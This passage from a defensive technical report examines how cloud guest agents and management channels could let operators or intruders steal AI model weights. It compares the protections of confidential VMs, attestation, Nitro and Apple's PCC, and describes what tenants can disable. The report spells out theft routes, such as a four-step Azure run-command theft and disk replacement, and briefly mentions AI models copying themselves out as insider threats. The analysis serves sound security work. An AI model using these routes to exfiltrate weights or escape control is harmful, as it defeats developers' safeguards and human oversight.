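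Anthropic named two other measures that affect remote access. One requires two people to approve access to the weights. This could stop an attacker who has stolen a single identity, but only if it also covers the ways to get root on a node, since someone with root can read the weights without approval. The other allows only approved programs to run. The approved programs would normally include the guest agent and the system's shell, so a run command could still work unless scripts also needed approval.

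### RAND's security levels and their successors

For two years, discussions about protecting weights have mostly used a scale from RAND's 2024 report, with five security levels matched to increasingly capable attackers. Security Level 1 corresponds to opportunistic criminals, and Security Level 5 (SL5) to the most important operations of the most capable states. The report identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the report. The report recommended only preliminary benchmarks for the levels, leaving a lot for others to specify.

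The most detailed successor is the SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues drafted in March 2026. It is meant to make SL5 possible for AI companies by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements list the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, though they don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft. Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

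Machines with direct access to the weights would sit in what the draft calls Weight Enclaves. Several of its rules would change or remove the command path:

- **No outside connections.** The whole network is cut off from external ones, so a guest agent could not collect instructions from a public cloud's control plane.
- **Only approved code.** All software needs testing and a cryptographic signature before it runs in an enclave. The draft also bans interactive coding environments there. An administrator could not improvise a script and send it as root.
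- **Two people for sensitive operations.** At least one of them must have the highest level of vetting.
- **A hardware limit on outgoing data.** It would hold even if every other defence had failed and nobody had noticed the theft.

HyperPod does almost the opposite by letting a single engineer, or her AI assistant, run any command as root from a web console. The comparison is a little unfair, because AWS built HyperPod for ordinary customers who want to repair a training job quickly. Most of them don't hold weights that a state would spend a billion dollars to steal, the budget the draft assumes. But a company whose models become that valuable would have to give up much of the service's convenience.

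The draft's hardware limit depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs the enclave has to send, and the draft calls for other controls where they aren't. The draft also treats AI models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against them to a later version. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the defences against states to help against such models too. The ban on unsigned code in the enclave probably would, because it applies to a model's commands as well as a person's.

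In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the five levels to research know-how. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a design for SL5 buildings that only run finished models. The buildings would have fixed software and data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND says companies could build them now with proven technology, but that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

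In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson wrote that the field lacked established standards, guidelines and best practices for AI data centres. Their draft says some high-security sites could limit the rate of traffic in and out, but it doesn't set a figure. A workshop held by NIST (2026) the same month had separate talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for Security Level 3 and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

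The standards must also specify whether the cloud provider counts as a possible thief. Anthropic's 2025 rules listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers its defences should resist. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that this must include such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run Anthropic's models. Requiring approval from two Anthropic employees would not restrain someone at one of those companies who controlled the host.

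## Whether the agent matters to an operator that already runs the host

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest leaving agents out of virtual machines as one way to restrict the operator. One objection is that the operator doesn't need an agent, because it already runs the hypervisor under every virtual machine.

### The argument that it makes no difference

A guest's memory is part of the host's memory, and on an ordinary virtual machine the hypervisor can read everything in the guest's part, including the decrypted weights and any disk encryption key the guest has loaded. The hypervisor can also pause a guest and copy its whole state, or write new code into a running program. While the guest is off, someone who controls the host can change files on an unencrypted disk so that the guest later runs a program of their choice as root.

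An insider at the operator who wanted to steal data undetected might avoid the agent, because a command sent through it can leave traces inside the guest, while reading memory from the host leaves none. The tenant's audit log wouldn't show the memory read either, since it covers calls to the management API and not work on the host. Removing the agent therefore closes the more detectable route but doesn't stop the operator from reading the guest's memory.

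All of this is true of anyone who controls the hypervisor. But the operator is a large company, and most of its employees and internal systems don't control it.

### Two replies

The agent may still matter if the operator guards its hosts more tightly than its control plane. An employee who maintains the service that delivers run commands, or an intruder who has broken into that service, may have no way to log in to a host but might still get root on a guest that has an agent.

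The other reply is that an agent makes theft easier and faster to scale. A thief who reads memory from the host gets raw bytes, and has to find the weights among them and reassemble them, one host at a time. An agent runs scripts inside the guest, where they can use its file names, keys and network connection. Azure's Linux agent checks for instructions so often that someone who controlled those instructions could quickly have a script running on thousands of machines.

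This second reply is weaker than it looks, because the control plane can also copy a guest's disk, or attach it to another machine, without any agent. Removing the agent does little to keep the weights from an intruder in the control plane if the cloud can decrypt the disk that holds them, but it helps much more if only the guest can.

The first reply depends on how a cloud restricts access to its own hosts, and AWS has published detailed claims about this.

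### Operator access to AWS's Nitro hosts

AWS introduced Nitro, its own virtualisation hardware and software, in 2017. According to AWS, no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read a guest's memory or read customer data on encrypted disks. Employees who maintain the servers have only a limited set of administrative APIs, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS admits that, as a result, its staff can't investigate a fault on a production host in place, so in rare cases they have to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware with the customer's help.

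AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that Nitro's components never open connections to the control plane. They wait for commands and accept only those that a narrow API defines. A guest agent, by contrast, opens the connection itself and can accept any script. AWS has kept its own hosts free of the kind of general command channel it offers for customers' guests.

AWS has also written the restriction into its service terms. In 2024, it said the restriction covers data customers send to GPUs on machine types including P4 and P5 (AWSInsider, 2024).

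In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to review seven of these claims. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, concluded that Nitro's design supported all seven. The claims include that no employee can log in to a host, that AWS logs every use of the administrative APIs, and that hosts run only signed software from an authorised deployment service. According to the review, employees' access tokens also expire quickly, and quotas cap the number of machines they can affect in a given period. Redford and Kuan compared the impact of a malicious compromise to that of a small hardware failure.

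However, the reviewers relied mostly on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS documents. They did no hands-on testing and couldn't confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. Their scope excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro cards, physical security, and any general assessment of the services that control EC2.

The review covered only APIs that manage hosts, whereas the SSM Agent's commands come from Systems Manager. It therefore gives no evidence either way about whether an AWS employee could send a command to a tenant's agent. AWS may restrict such commands as tightly as it restricts access to hosts. But if AWS's claims about its hosts are right, the agent matters more there than it would on a cloud with looser restrictions on host access, because it is one of the few ways for something outside a guest to run code in it.

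In June 2026, AWS added a mathematical proof for part of this design. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component of the hypervisor that every access to a guest's memory must go through. AWS proved that this component keeps each guest's data confidential and protects it from tampering. The proof is 330,000 lines long, all checked by computer, according to Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026). It covers the functions that start, run and shut down a guest, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. At launch, the component ran only on machines with AWS's Graviton5 processor, so it did not run on the P4 and P5 GPU machines, which use Intel or AMD processors.

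The proof would still hold if a thief stole weights through an agent, because an agent that reads a file and sends it out over the guest's own network connection doesn't cross the barrier between guest and host.

### Encrypted memory and the agent inside it

Confidential VMs, which clouds have offered since about 2020, rely on the processor instead of the operator's promise to protect a guest's memory. The processor encrypts each guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't read, so the host can read only encrypted data. The two main versions are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Azure's SEV-SNP machines became generally available in July 2022, according to Red Hat.

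From about 2023, Nvidia's H100 extended this protection to GPUs. With it enabled, the guest and the GPU communicate over an encrypted connection, and the GPU blocks the host from reading its memory. The host can still switch the machine off, but if the hardware works as intended, it can no longer copy the weights out of memory. This removes the main reason to think the agent makes no difference.

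The agent, however, is inside the encrypted guest. The processor decrypts memory for any code that runs there, and it can't tell whether an instruction to run that code came from the tenant or from the host. On Azure, the theft could go like this:

1. The agent asks WireServer, which is on the host side, for the goal state.
2. The reply lists the Custom Script Extension, along with a script.
3. The agent installs the extension, which runs the script as root.
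4. The script reads the weights in plaintext and sends them over the network.

The memory encryption works correctly throughout. Restricting the agent to packages signed by Microsoft wouldn't help much, because the Custom Script Extension is a genuine Microsoft package.

The agent gives whoever controls the host little extra access to an ordinary virtual machine, but in a confidential VM it could restore the access that encryption removes. There is no known case of an operator using the agent this way, but the steps use only documented features.

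### Agents in Azure's and Google's confidential VMs

Microsoft publishes a guide to building a confidential VM without the agent. The tenant removes the Linux agent from an Ubuntu image and adds a small program that notifies Azure when the machine is ready, as the agent normally does. The finished machine can't use extensions. Automatic scaling is limited in a scale set of these machines, though manual rules still work. In a companion guide, the tenant removes every account with administrator rights from the image to produce what Microsoft calls an "admin-less" machine.

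Both are optional, and a tenant who starts a confidential VM from a standard image will probably find the agent installed. The guide to removing the agent explains what the tenant loses but gives no security reason to remove it, so a tenant could easily assume that removal is only for unusual cases. Removal is close to essential for a tenant who chose a confidential VM because they distrust the host.

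Google's position is harder to establish. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* says that the specialised product Confidential Space disables remote access and cloud-specific tools, but it doesn't discuss the guest agent in ordinary Confidential VMs. A tenant should assume that a Confidential VM made from one of Google's public images has the agent, unless an inspection shows otherwise. If the agent is present, anyone who controls the metadata could get root. The newer encrypted connection to the metadata server doesn't prevent this, because it only proves that the answers come from Google.

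### Why attestation doesn't cover later commands

Before a tenant sends weights to a confidential machine, it can demand an attestation of the software the machine started with. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes how this works on AWS:

1. The tenant builds a disk image and records its reference measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the software and settings in it.
2. The tenant starts a machine from the image. A virtual security chip called NitroTPM measures what the machine actually loads.
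3. The machine produces a signed document that contains these measurements and a public key.
4. AWS's key management service compares the measurements with those in the tenant's policy. If they match, it encrypts its response with the public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

The machine can now decrypt the weights. If someone uses a run command to steal them an hour later, the measurements stay the same, because the agent and the shell were both in the approved image and the chip didn't measure the new script at boot. If the tenant requested a second attestation after the theft, it would return the same values. They would still accurately describe the approved image, which includes an agent that runs commands sent from outside the machine.

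Automatic updates make this worse, because the agent may have replaced its own code since the tenant measured it.

Intel's TDX has additional registers that software can update after boot, so an agent could in principle record each command there before running it. But the tenant would have to trust the agent to do so, and whoever checked the record would need to know which commands were acceptable. The machine would also already have the key by the time anyone checked the record.

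The practical answer is to measure an image that has no agent. AWS's *Sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description* leaves out the SSM Agent, cloud-init, the SSH server and EC2 Instance Connect, another tool for SSH access. It also disables the serial console and a command port on the program that keeps the clock accurate. It removes the package that displays a message at login, because operators could use that package to change how a running machine behaves. The system disk is read-only, and temporary changes disappear at the next restart. A cluster such as HyperPod, which administrators reach through Systems Manager, would need a different method of repair to work this way.

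AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* presents these removals as protection from the tenant's own staff, since in AWS's view Nitro already keeps AWS's staff out. But the SSM Agent takes its instructions from an AWS service, so removing it also protects the tenant from misuse of that service.

AWS made this kind of attestation generally available in September 2025, including on machines with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025). Tenants could already build an image that kept their own administrators out, but they couldn't verify that a particular machine was running it. Tenants are still responsible for what goes into the image, so an attested machine can contain an agent if the tenant leaves one in.

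On AWS, the company that runs the host also signs the attestation and supplies NitroTPM and the key service. The attestation is good evidence that a careless administrator or an outside intruder hasn't compromised the VM, but a tenant who distrusts AWS itself still has to rely on AWS's assurance.

### A policy for the Kata agent

Some systems can't work without their agent. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, runs each Kubernetes pod in its own confidential VM, where the Kata agent starts the containers on instructions from the host. Kubernetes also has an "exec" feature that starts a command inside a running container, which gives an administrator much the same power as Run Command.

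The project treats the cluster's administrator as untrusted. According to Red Hat (2025), it therefore also treats any attempt to run a command in a pod or read its logs as untrusted. A policy inside the guest lists the requests the Kata agent may accept, so the agent can start the approved containers and refuse all other requests.

Edgeless Systems' *Advanced debugging* explains how to get a debugging shell in Contrast, a product for running confidential containers. An engineer has to change the policy so that the agent accepts exec requests and the messages that carry input and output, and also add a special container to the pod. Edgeless Systems warns users never to do this in production or with sensitive data.

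The host delivers the policy along with the rest of the pod's configuration, so it could try to substitute a looser one. To prevent this, the guest's attestation has to cover the policy, and the service that holds the keys has to withhold them from a guest with the wrong policy. The policy also has to specify which containers the agent may start. If it allowed any container, the host could start one that reads the weights, even with exec blocked.

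This is the closest of these designs to a guest agent that a tenant could safely keep. It suits a pod because the legitimate requests are few and known in advance, whereas a general administration agent is useful because it can run commands that nobody predicted.

### Nitro Enclaves and Confidential Space

Nitro Enclaves, which AWS launched in 2020, keep the agent but move sensitive work away from it. A tenant creates an enclave, a separate environment, using some of the processor cores and memory of one of its machines, called the parent. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a transcript of an AWS talk, explains that an enclave has no outside network connection, no permanent storage and no root user. Its only connection is a local channel to the parent.

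The parent can run an SSM Agent like any other machine. Someone who used it to get root on the parent could shut the enclave down or interfere with the data passing through the channel, but couldn't read the enclave's memory. They could also start an altered enclave, but its measurements would be different, so the key service would not release the key to it.

AWS has published an example that runs an encrypted language model in an enclave to protect both the model and patients' data. But enclaves use CPU cores, not GPUs, so they are unsuitable for the largest models. In the AWS talk, the presenters described the newer attestation of whole machines as a way to bring enclave-like protection to GPUs.

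Google's Confidential Space is meant for cases where one party owns the data and another runs the machine. A model developer could use it to let a customer run a model without seeing its weights. It comes in two images. The production image runs a single program once, without remote access. The debug image has an SSH server and gives the person running the machine root access. According to Google Cloud, the debug machine keeps running after the program finishes so engineers can log in and look for faults.

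The data's owner decides which image is acceptable. Production images carry labels such as STABLE, which means Google still supports that version. Debug images carry no such labels, so a machine running one can't get the key if the owner's policy releases it only to images labeled STABLE.

In May 2025, three NCC Group consultants began assessing a version of Confidential Space that used Intel's TDX and spread trust among several companies. AWS held the encrypted data and its keys, Google ran the program, and an Intel service checked the attestation. Unlike the reviewers of Nitro, the consultants tested the running system and read part of its source code. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025) reports no major flaws, with seven problems rated as low risk and none higher.

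Pey and colleagues' most relevant warning is that if the data's owner forgets to check for the STABLE label, the person running the machine can use the debug image, log in as root, and steal the token that unlocks the data. They found no existing control that would prevent this, so protection against a root shell depends on one line in the owner's policy.

Pey and colleagues also listed Google's management API and the metadata server as possible attack routes, since the production image still gets its configuration through them. Another program in the image fetches optional settings, called experiments, which the system applies if the workload permits. These channels are much narrower than a run command, but they still carry the operator's instructions into the guest. Most programs in the image run as root, and they recommended confining them more strictly so that a flaw in one would give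 an attacker less access.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple set a stricter rule for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers must not contain privileged interfaces that would let Apple's reliability engineers get around the privacy protections. In a passage quoted by Gruber (2024), Apple says it deliberately left out remote shells and interactive debugging. The servers can't enter developer mode, don't include the tools that debugging needs, and won't load code that lacks the right signature. The signature requirement goes further than removing an agent, because it also makes it hard for an intruder to install a replacement.

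At first, Apple ran PCC only on its own chips in its own data centres, where it was both tenant and operator. In June 2026, it extended the system to Google Cloud, so it had to deal with a host that belongs to another company. The system runs there on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors that support TDX. Nvidia says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation and run in confidential mode.

Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop attacks from outside the guest, which suggests that it doesn't consider a confidential VM sufficient. One of its concerns is side channels, in which an attacker infers secret data from effects such as timing. Apple bans privileged access in the host's software as well as the guest's, and says that outside researchers will be able to inspect all the software. Google Cloud says that the host software is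 open source and that the two companies developed it together.

Apple took three further precautions:

- Its devices trust only server software that Apple has approved, whoever owns the building.
- A public record lists all the Google hardware in the system, and nobody can remove entries from it.
- For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on security hardware from at least two independent companies, so one dishonest supplier can't forge it.

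Few tenants could persuade a cloud provider to rebuild its host software for them. Even Apple didn't have all the protections ready at launch, and planned to add them gradually over a summer preview.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw that PCC has also had, CVE-2026-20685. It is a path traversal flaw, the same type of mistake Beber found in the SSM Agent. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) explains that Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of Sentry, exploited a faulty check during server startup to write files with the system's highest privileges. He could then divert data about the AI requests to his own machine. He received a $150,000 reward. A server with no command channel still has to accept files and settings from outside when it starts, and a mistake in handling them can give an attacker similar power.

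### Deployments for AI and what they leave open

By late 2026, large companies were using these designs for AI. Google hosts PCC and also has its own similar system, Private AI Compute. In September, Google DeepMind announced in *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) that the system could now keep a user's data between requests and across devices. Apple's rules for PCC forbid keeping such data. A system that stores it has to protect it for much longer, including while engineers update the software that can read it.

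In November, Google introduced the TPU 8tx, the first confidential version of its AI chip. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, Google paired it with AMD processors, probably because the confidential software auditors had already examined runs only on the type of processor AMD and Intel make.

Apple and Google present their systems mainly as protection for users' data. The same measures should make weights harder to steal, but a company that wants to protect users from itself has to give up its own access to the machines, while one that worries only about its weights may want to keep a way in for its engineers, which an intruder could also use. AWS addresses weights directly, and Wilson lists keeping them from operators as one of the requirements for running AI models. None of these companies has published an audit that tests whether someone at the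 operator could steal weights from a working GPU machine.

Debugging is a problem in all these designs. Some faults appear only in production, as Red Hat points out, and an engineer who can't log in has to reproduce them on a test machine that behaves differently. Large AI clusters break down often, so there will be constant pressure to allow a shell for emergencies. With Contrast and Confidential Space, the key service can detect that exception and withhold the key. This protects the weights only if the exception requires a restart, because the attestation wouldn't reveal a shell opened on a machine that already had the key.

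Someone also has to decide which measurements count as correct. With Confidential Space, Intel's service checks a machine's firmware against reference values that Google supplies and signs. Because an insider might alter those values to make Intel's service accept modified firmware, Pey and colleagues recommended requiring several people to approve each change. The STABLE label raises a similar concern, because an owner who accepts it also accepts images that Google hasn't built yet.

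These reviews examined the hardware less closely. Pey and colleagues excluded TDX from their tests, and the Nitro review excluded the cards and the hypervisor. Commercial chips don't yet meet Thiergart and colleagues' requirement for isolating a GPU from its machine. If that isolation fails, whoever controls the host can read the weights again, even if the agent has been removed.

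## What a tenant can switch off in 2026 and what it costs

A tenant can restrict or remove the agents in its own machines. How long the change lasts depends on where the tenant makes it.

### Control-plane settings and changes inside the guest

On Windows, Google's agent creates administrator accounts and resets passwords for people with the right cloud permissions. *Preventing users from requesting Windows credentials on GCP* (2021) describes how a tenant can turn this off, either by adding an entry to the machine's metadata or by editing a configuration file on its disk. Anyone who can edit the metadata can delete the entry, and that may include the people the tenant wanted to restrict. Undoing the file change requires administrator rights inside the guest or control of its disk.

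On all three clouds, anyone who controls the control plane, whether the operator or someone who has stolen a powerful tenant identity, can reverse a setting stored there. But a change made inside the guest lasts until someone rebuilds the machine or alters its disk.

A company can apply control-plane settings to the whole organisation so that a thief who has become an administrator of one account or project can't reverse them, though the operator still can. Changes inside the guest cover only one disk, so if a tenant removes the agent from a running machine but not from the image, the next machine made from that image will have the agent.

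### Azure

The mildest control on Azure is a policy that denies chosen extensions. Microsoft shows how to write one that blocks a particular publisher's extensions on a group of machines. The policy may not stop Run Command, which has its own permissions, so a tenant should test whether it does.

A stronger setting disallows all extension operations on a machine. Microsoft's *Disable or remove the Linux Agent from VMs and images* describes this as the option for tenants who may want extensions later, because the agent stays installed and one command reverses the setting. It should also block the action form of Run Command, which runs as an extension. Before applying the setting, the tenant has to delete any existing extensions, or Azure will keep trying to send their settings to the machine and time out after 40 minutes.

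A tenant can turn off extensions inside the guest by changing one line in the Linux agent's configuration file. The agent keeps running without them. Tenants who need password resets, backup or monitoring should leave extensions on, according to a comment in Debian's *Microsoft Azure Linux Agent Configuration*.

A tenant can also decline the agent when creating a machine, but this doesn't delete a copy already in the image. According to Microsoft's *VMs without WALinuxAgent*, that copy may still set up the machine and then sleep indefinitely. To remove it, the tenant has to uninstall the package.

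Microsoft's advice on uninstalling the agent is inconsistent. *VMs without WALinuxAgent* advises against it and says there is no safe way to disable the agent on an existing machine. The removal guide gives steps for removing it from a running machine, which Microsoft still published in September 2026. The guide recommends keeping the agent's leftover files, because the tenant can't reinstall it without them. On a machine that holds model weights, preventing reinstallation may be a reason to delete those files.

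Removing the agent can leave cloud-init in place, and cloud-init still runs boot scripts on new machines. Microsoft's *Creating generalized images without a provisioning agent* explains how to build an image with neither the agent nor cloud-init.

### AWS

AWS permissions can limit a person to certain command documents and machines, but people can sometimes get around those limits. For machines that hold weights, a tenant could instead deny nearly everyone SendCommand, StartSession and the related permissions that Wittig listed.

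The tenant can also withhold the credentials that the SSM Agent needs, but one setting can restore them across a whole region. AWS's *Managing EC2 instances automatically with Default Host Management Configuration* says that machines may take up to 30 minutes to start using the new role after an administrator turns this setting on. The setting works only on machines with agent version 3.2.582.0 or later and the newer version of the metadata service. AWS supplies a sample organisation-wide policy that stops non-administrators from changing it. Since May 2025, tenants have been able to decline these default permissions when they set up the newer version of Systems Manager (AWS, 2025).

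An agent without credentials still runs as root, so a local process may be able to exploit a flaw in it. Uninstalling the agent removes that risk and, on Linux, takes one package manager command. But AWS's *Manually installing and uninstalling SSM Agent on EC2 instances for Linux* says that tenants can install the agent through user data, so a boot script can reinstall it.

### Google Cloud

Google's organisation policies can reject some metadata changes. Google Cloud's *Managed constraints* lists policies that require OS Login, block project-wide SSH keys and keep the serial console off. Google checks them only when someone creates or updates a machine, so a machine that already accepts project-wide keys still accepts them. Tenants can exempt machines by tag, but then they also have to control who can attach that tag.

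None of the listed policies blocks startup scripts. One prevents people from turning off VM Manager, whose agent can run scripts as root. A company might adopt that policy to make sure its machines get patches, without realising that it also keeps open a way to run commands on them.

Settings inside the guest go further. The core plugin itself has to stay, but Google Cloud's *Configure the guest agent* describes how to turn off many of its functions:

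- On Linux, the agent can stop managing accounts and SSH keys.
- It can ignore startup and shutdown scripts in the metadata.
- It can stop contacting the service that installs extensions.

Without the last of these, a change to an extension policy typically reaches machines within a minute, according to Google Cloud's *Manage VM extensions by using extension policies*. A policy with no labels covers every machine in the project. Google Cloud's *Install VM extensions by creating extension policies* names only three extensions that a policy can install.

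After these changes, the core plugin still runs as root, reads the metadata and sets up the network. The tenant also has to check that the changes took effect. On Linux, the agent reads three configuration files, and the one tenants normally edit has the lowest priority, so a distributor's file can override it. Someone who can edit the metadata can also bring back the older agent, so it is worth testing the settings with that version too.

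A tenant can instead remove the software. Ubuntu lists several Google packages, and the main one contains both the guest agent and the program that runs startup scripts. If a tenant removes only that package, the OS Config agent stays and can still apply OS policies as root.

### The controls against the four parties

| Control | Where it is | Holder of tenant credentials | Operator | Local process | Outsider on the network |
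|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who may send commands | Control plane | Blocks identities without permission | No effect | Helps only if the instance role could send commands | No effect |
| Azure's ban on extension operations | Control plane | Works until someone lifts it | No effect | Little effect, because the agent still runs | No effect |
| No credentials for the SSM Agent | Control plane | Works until someone grants a role | No dependable effect | Little effect, because the agent still runs | No effect |
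| Google's organisation policies | Control plane | Block some metadata changes, but not startup scripts | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Functions turned off in the agent's configuration | Guest | Works until someone alters the disk | Narrows the agent route, but not access through the host | Leaves less code to attack | Little effect |
| Agent removed | Guest | Blocks commands, but not new boot scripts or disk changes | Closes the agent route, but not access through the host | Removes that agent's flaws | Matters for agents that accept connections, such as OMI |

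The control-plane settings don't restrain the cloud operator, because the operator's systems store and enforce them. They are still worthwhile because APT29, UNC3944 and Storm-2949 all relied on tenants' or service providers' identities, and tighter permissions could have limited what those identities could do.

### Ways back in after removal

AWS publishes an automated procedure for installing the SSM Agent on a machine that lacks it. The procedure stops the machine, adds an installation script to its user data and starts it again. The script runs only if the machine has cloud-init or, on Windows, the launch agent. Removing the SSM Agent but leaving cloud-init therefore blocks the quick way to run code on the machine but still allows this slower one.

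Removing cloud-init doesn't help if someone replaces the whole system disk. AWS's *Replace the root volume for an Amazon EC2 instance without stopping it* explains that the machine keeps its network addresses, its instance role and the data on its other disks. An intruder who supplied the new disk would therefore control a machine that still had its original permissions and perhaps a local copy of the weights.

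Replacing a root volume became easier in July 2026. The replacement used to come from a snapshot or a machine image, but a tenant can now prepare a disk and swap it in directly, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports using an EBS volume for Replace Root Volume* (2026). AWS introduced the option for customers who need particular software on the disk before an application starts, and it would suit an intruder for the same reason.

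Someone with enough cloud permissions can also attach the system disk to another machine, or copy it and read the copy there. These routes have different effects on the weights:

| Route on AWS | Interruption | Weights in memory | Weights on temporary local disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New boot script | Stop and start | Lost | Lost |
| Replaced system disk | Automatic reboot | Lost | Kept |
| System disk moved to another machine | Stop | Lost | Lost |
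| Copy of the system disk | None | Unaffected, and not in the copy | Unaffected, and not in the copy |

Copying the disk is the only one of the four that doesn't interrupt the machine. It exposes any weights, passwords or keys stored on the system disk. Encryption helps only if the intruder can't get the decryption key.

The other three clear the weights from memory, but this may protect them only briefly. When the machine restarts, it normally reloads the model, and an intruder's script or replacement system could be running as root by then. The outage might alert someone, especially if it interrupts a training job. A key service that requires attestation can withhold the key from an altered machine. On AWS machines with a NitroTPM chip, replacing the disk from a machine image also resets the chip and generates new keys, so the new system shouldn't be able to open files the old one locked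 using the chip.

To reach weights in memory without a restart, an intruder needs another way into the running machine. SSH and the serial console remain available if the tenant has left them enabled, and privileged containers remain available on a Kubernetes node. Access through the host also remains available unless the machine is a confidential VM.

### What the tenant loses

On Azure, a machine without the agent can't use extensions for backup, monitoring, disk encryption or replication to another site. Administrators also lose the extensions that reset passwords and SSH keys, so a lockout is harder to fix. Azure's portal lists the agent as "Not Ready" and may show the machine's name as unavailable. Microsoft's rule for automated configuration reviews, *Virtual Machine agent is not provisioned*, rates a missing agent as an important problem, which puts pressure on tenants to reinstall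 it.

AWS tenants lose Session Manager, as well as Systems Manager's patching and inventory of installed software. On a HyperPod cluster, they would also lose the documented way to reach the nodes.

On Google Cloud, the agent sets up extra network connections, corrects the clock and, on Windows, supports failover clusters. It also renews the certificates for the encrypted metadata connection. A tenant who removes the agent has to replace whichever of these functions the machine needs.

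Some managed services don't let tenants remove the guest agent. In AWS Managed Services, AWS staff operate the tenant's machines, and AWS's *Onboarding EC2 instances to Accelerate* requires the SSM Agent on all of them. If the agent is missing from a Linux machine, the service can reinstall it by temporarily replacing the tenant's boot script. AWS's *SSM Agent automatic installation* says reinstallation is on by default for accounts that joined after 3 June 2024, and tenants have to contact AWS staff to turn it off. The feature doesn't cover machines in Auto Scaling groups, which AWS creates and replaces automatically.

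Reinstallation stops the machine, and on a GPU machine the data lost could include a training checkpoint the tenant hadn't copied elsewhere. Withholding credentials doesn't work with this service either, because the service adds the permissions its agents need, according to AWS's *Automated instance configuration changes*.

Software vendors differ on whether to use the agent and its extensions. Some security and monitoring products are installed as Azure extensions, which require the agent. But the storage company NetApp hasn't tested its Azure product with extensions and tells customers to remove any they have installed, according to its *Are there any risks with CVO while Azure VM extensions are installed*. Martin (2023), in *aviatrix-companion-gateway-v8 Azure VM Agent*, asked why the agent wasn't ready on Aviatrix's networking machines. The reply was that Aviatrix doesn't install it,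 mainly to protect performance and availability, and that the agent had malfunctioned and leaked memory. Removing the agent may break one vendor's support terms and satisfy another's, so tenants have to check each product.

### Replacing machines instead of repairing them

Patching is the hardest of these losses to accept, because an unpatched machine may be easier to attack than one with an agent. Instead of patching running machines, a tenant can build a new image with the patches, test it and replace all the machines that run the old one. If the system disk is also read-only, an intruder can't make lasting changes to it from inside the guest.

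GPU machines used to be awkward to manage this way because the usual method starts new machines and shuts down the old ones, and spare GPU machines may not be available. In November 2025, AWS gave Auto Scaling groups a way to replace the system disks of existing machines instead. *Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling now supports root volume replacement through instance refresh* (2025) describes this as especially useful for GPU machines. The machines also keep the data on their temporary local disks, so they may not have to download a large model again.

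Replacing the root volume still causes an interruption. AWS's *Replace root volumes during instance refresh* says the application keeps running during the replacement, but AWS's more detailed guide to the underlying feature says the machine reboots and loses the contents of its memory. A tenant should plan for a reboot and have other machines answer users' requests while the model reloads. The feature also doesn't work on bare-metal servers other than Macs.

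This method moves the power to run code as root from the agent to the system that builds images. Anyone who can alter an image, or who has permission to replace system disks, can decide what runs on every machine that uses it. But the tenant can require two people to review an image before any machine starts from it, whereas an administrator can write and send a run command within a minute. Repairs are slower, because engineers who would have fixed a setting in place have to build and test an image instead. The reboot may also erase evidence of what caused the fault.

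### The case for keeping a well-governed agent

AWS's case for Session Manager over SSH is also a good argument against removing agents everywhere. If a company uninstalls the SSM Agent and its engineers start sharing SSH keys instead, it loses central logs and the ability to revoke access quickly, while the keys still provide a route to root. The company may well have been safer with the agent, provided that few people could send commands and the agent stayed up to date.

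On machines outside Azure, the Azure Arc agent can keep a local list of the extensions it allows or blocks. Microsoft recommends using this list to block the Custom Script Extension on machines that don't need it. The tenant can still use monitoring and other chosen extensions, and a thief with stolen cloud credentials can't lift the restriction from the control plane. On Azure's own machines, the setting in the Linux agent's configuration file turns off all extensions.

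A machine that only serves a finished model needs an agent less than most, because the tenant knows in advance what software it should run and another machine can take over if it fails. Research machines are harder to run without an agent, because engineers change the software often and need to investigate failures while a job is still in memory.
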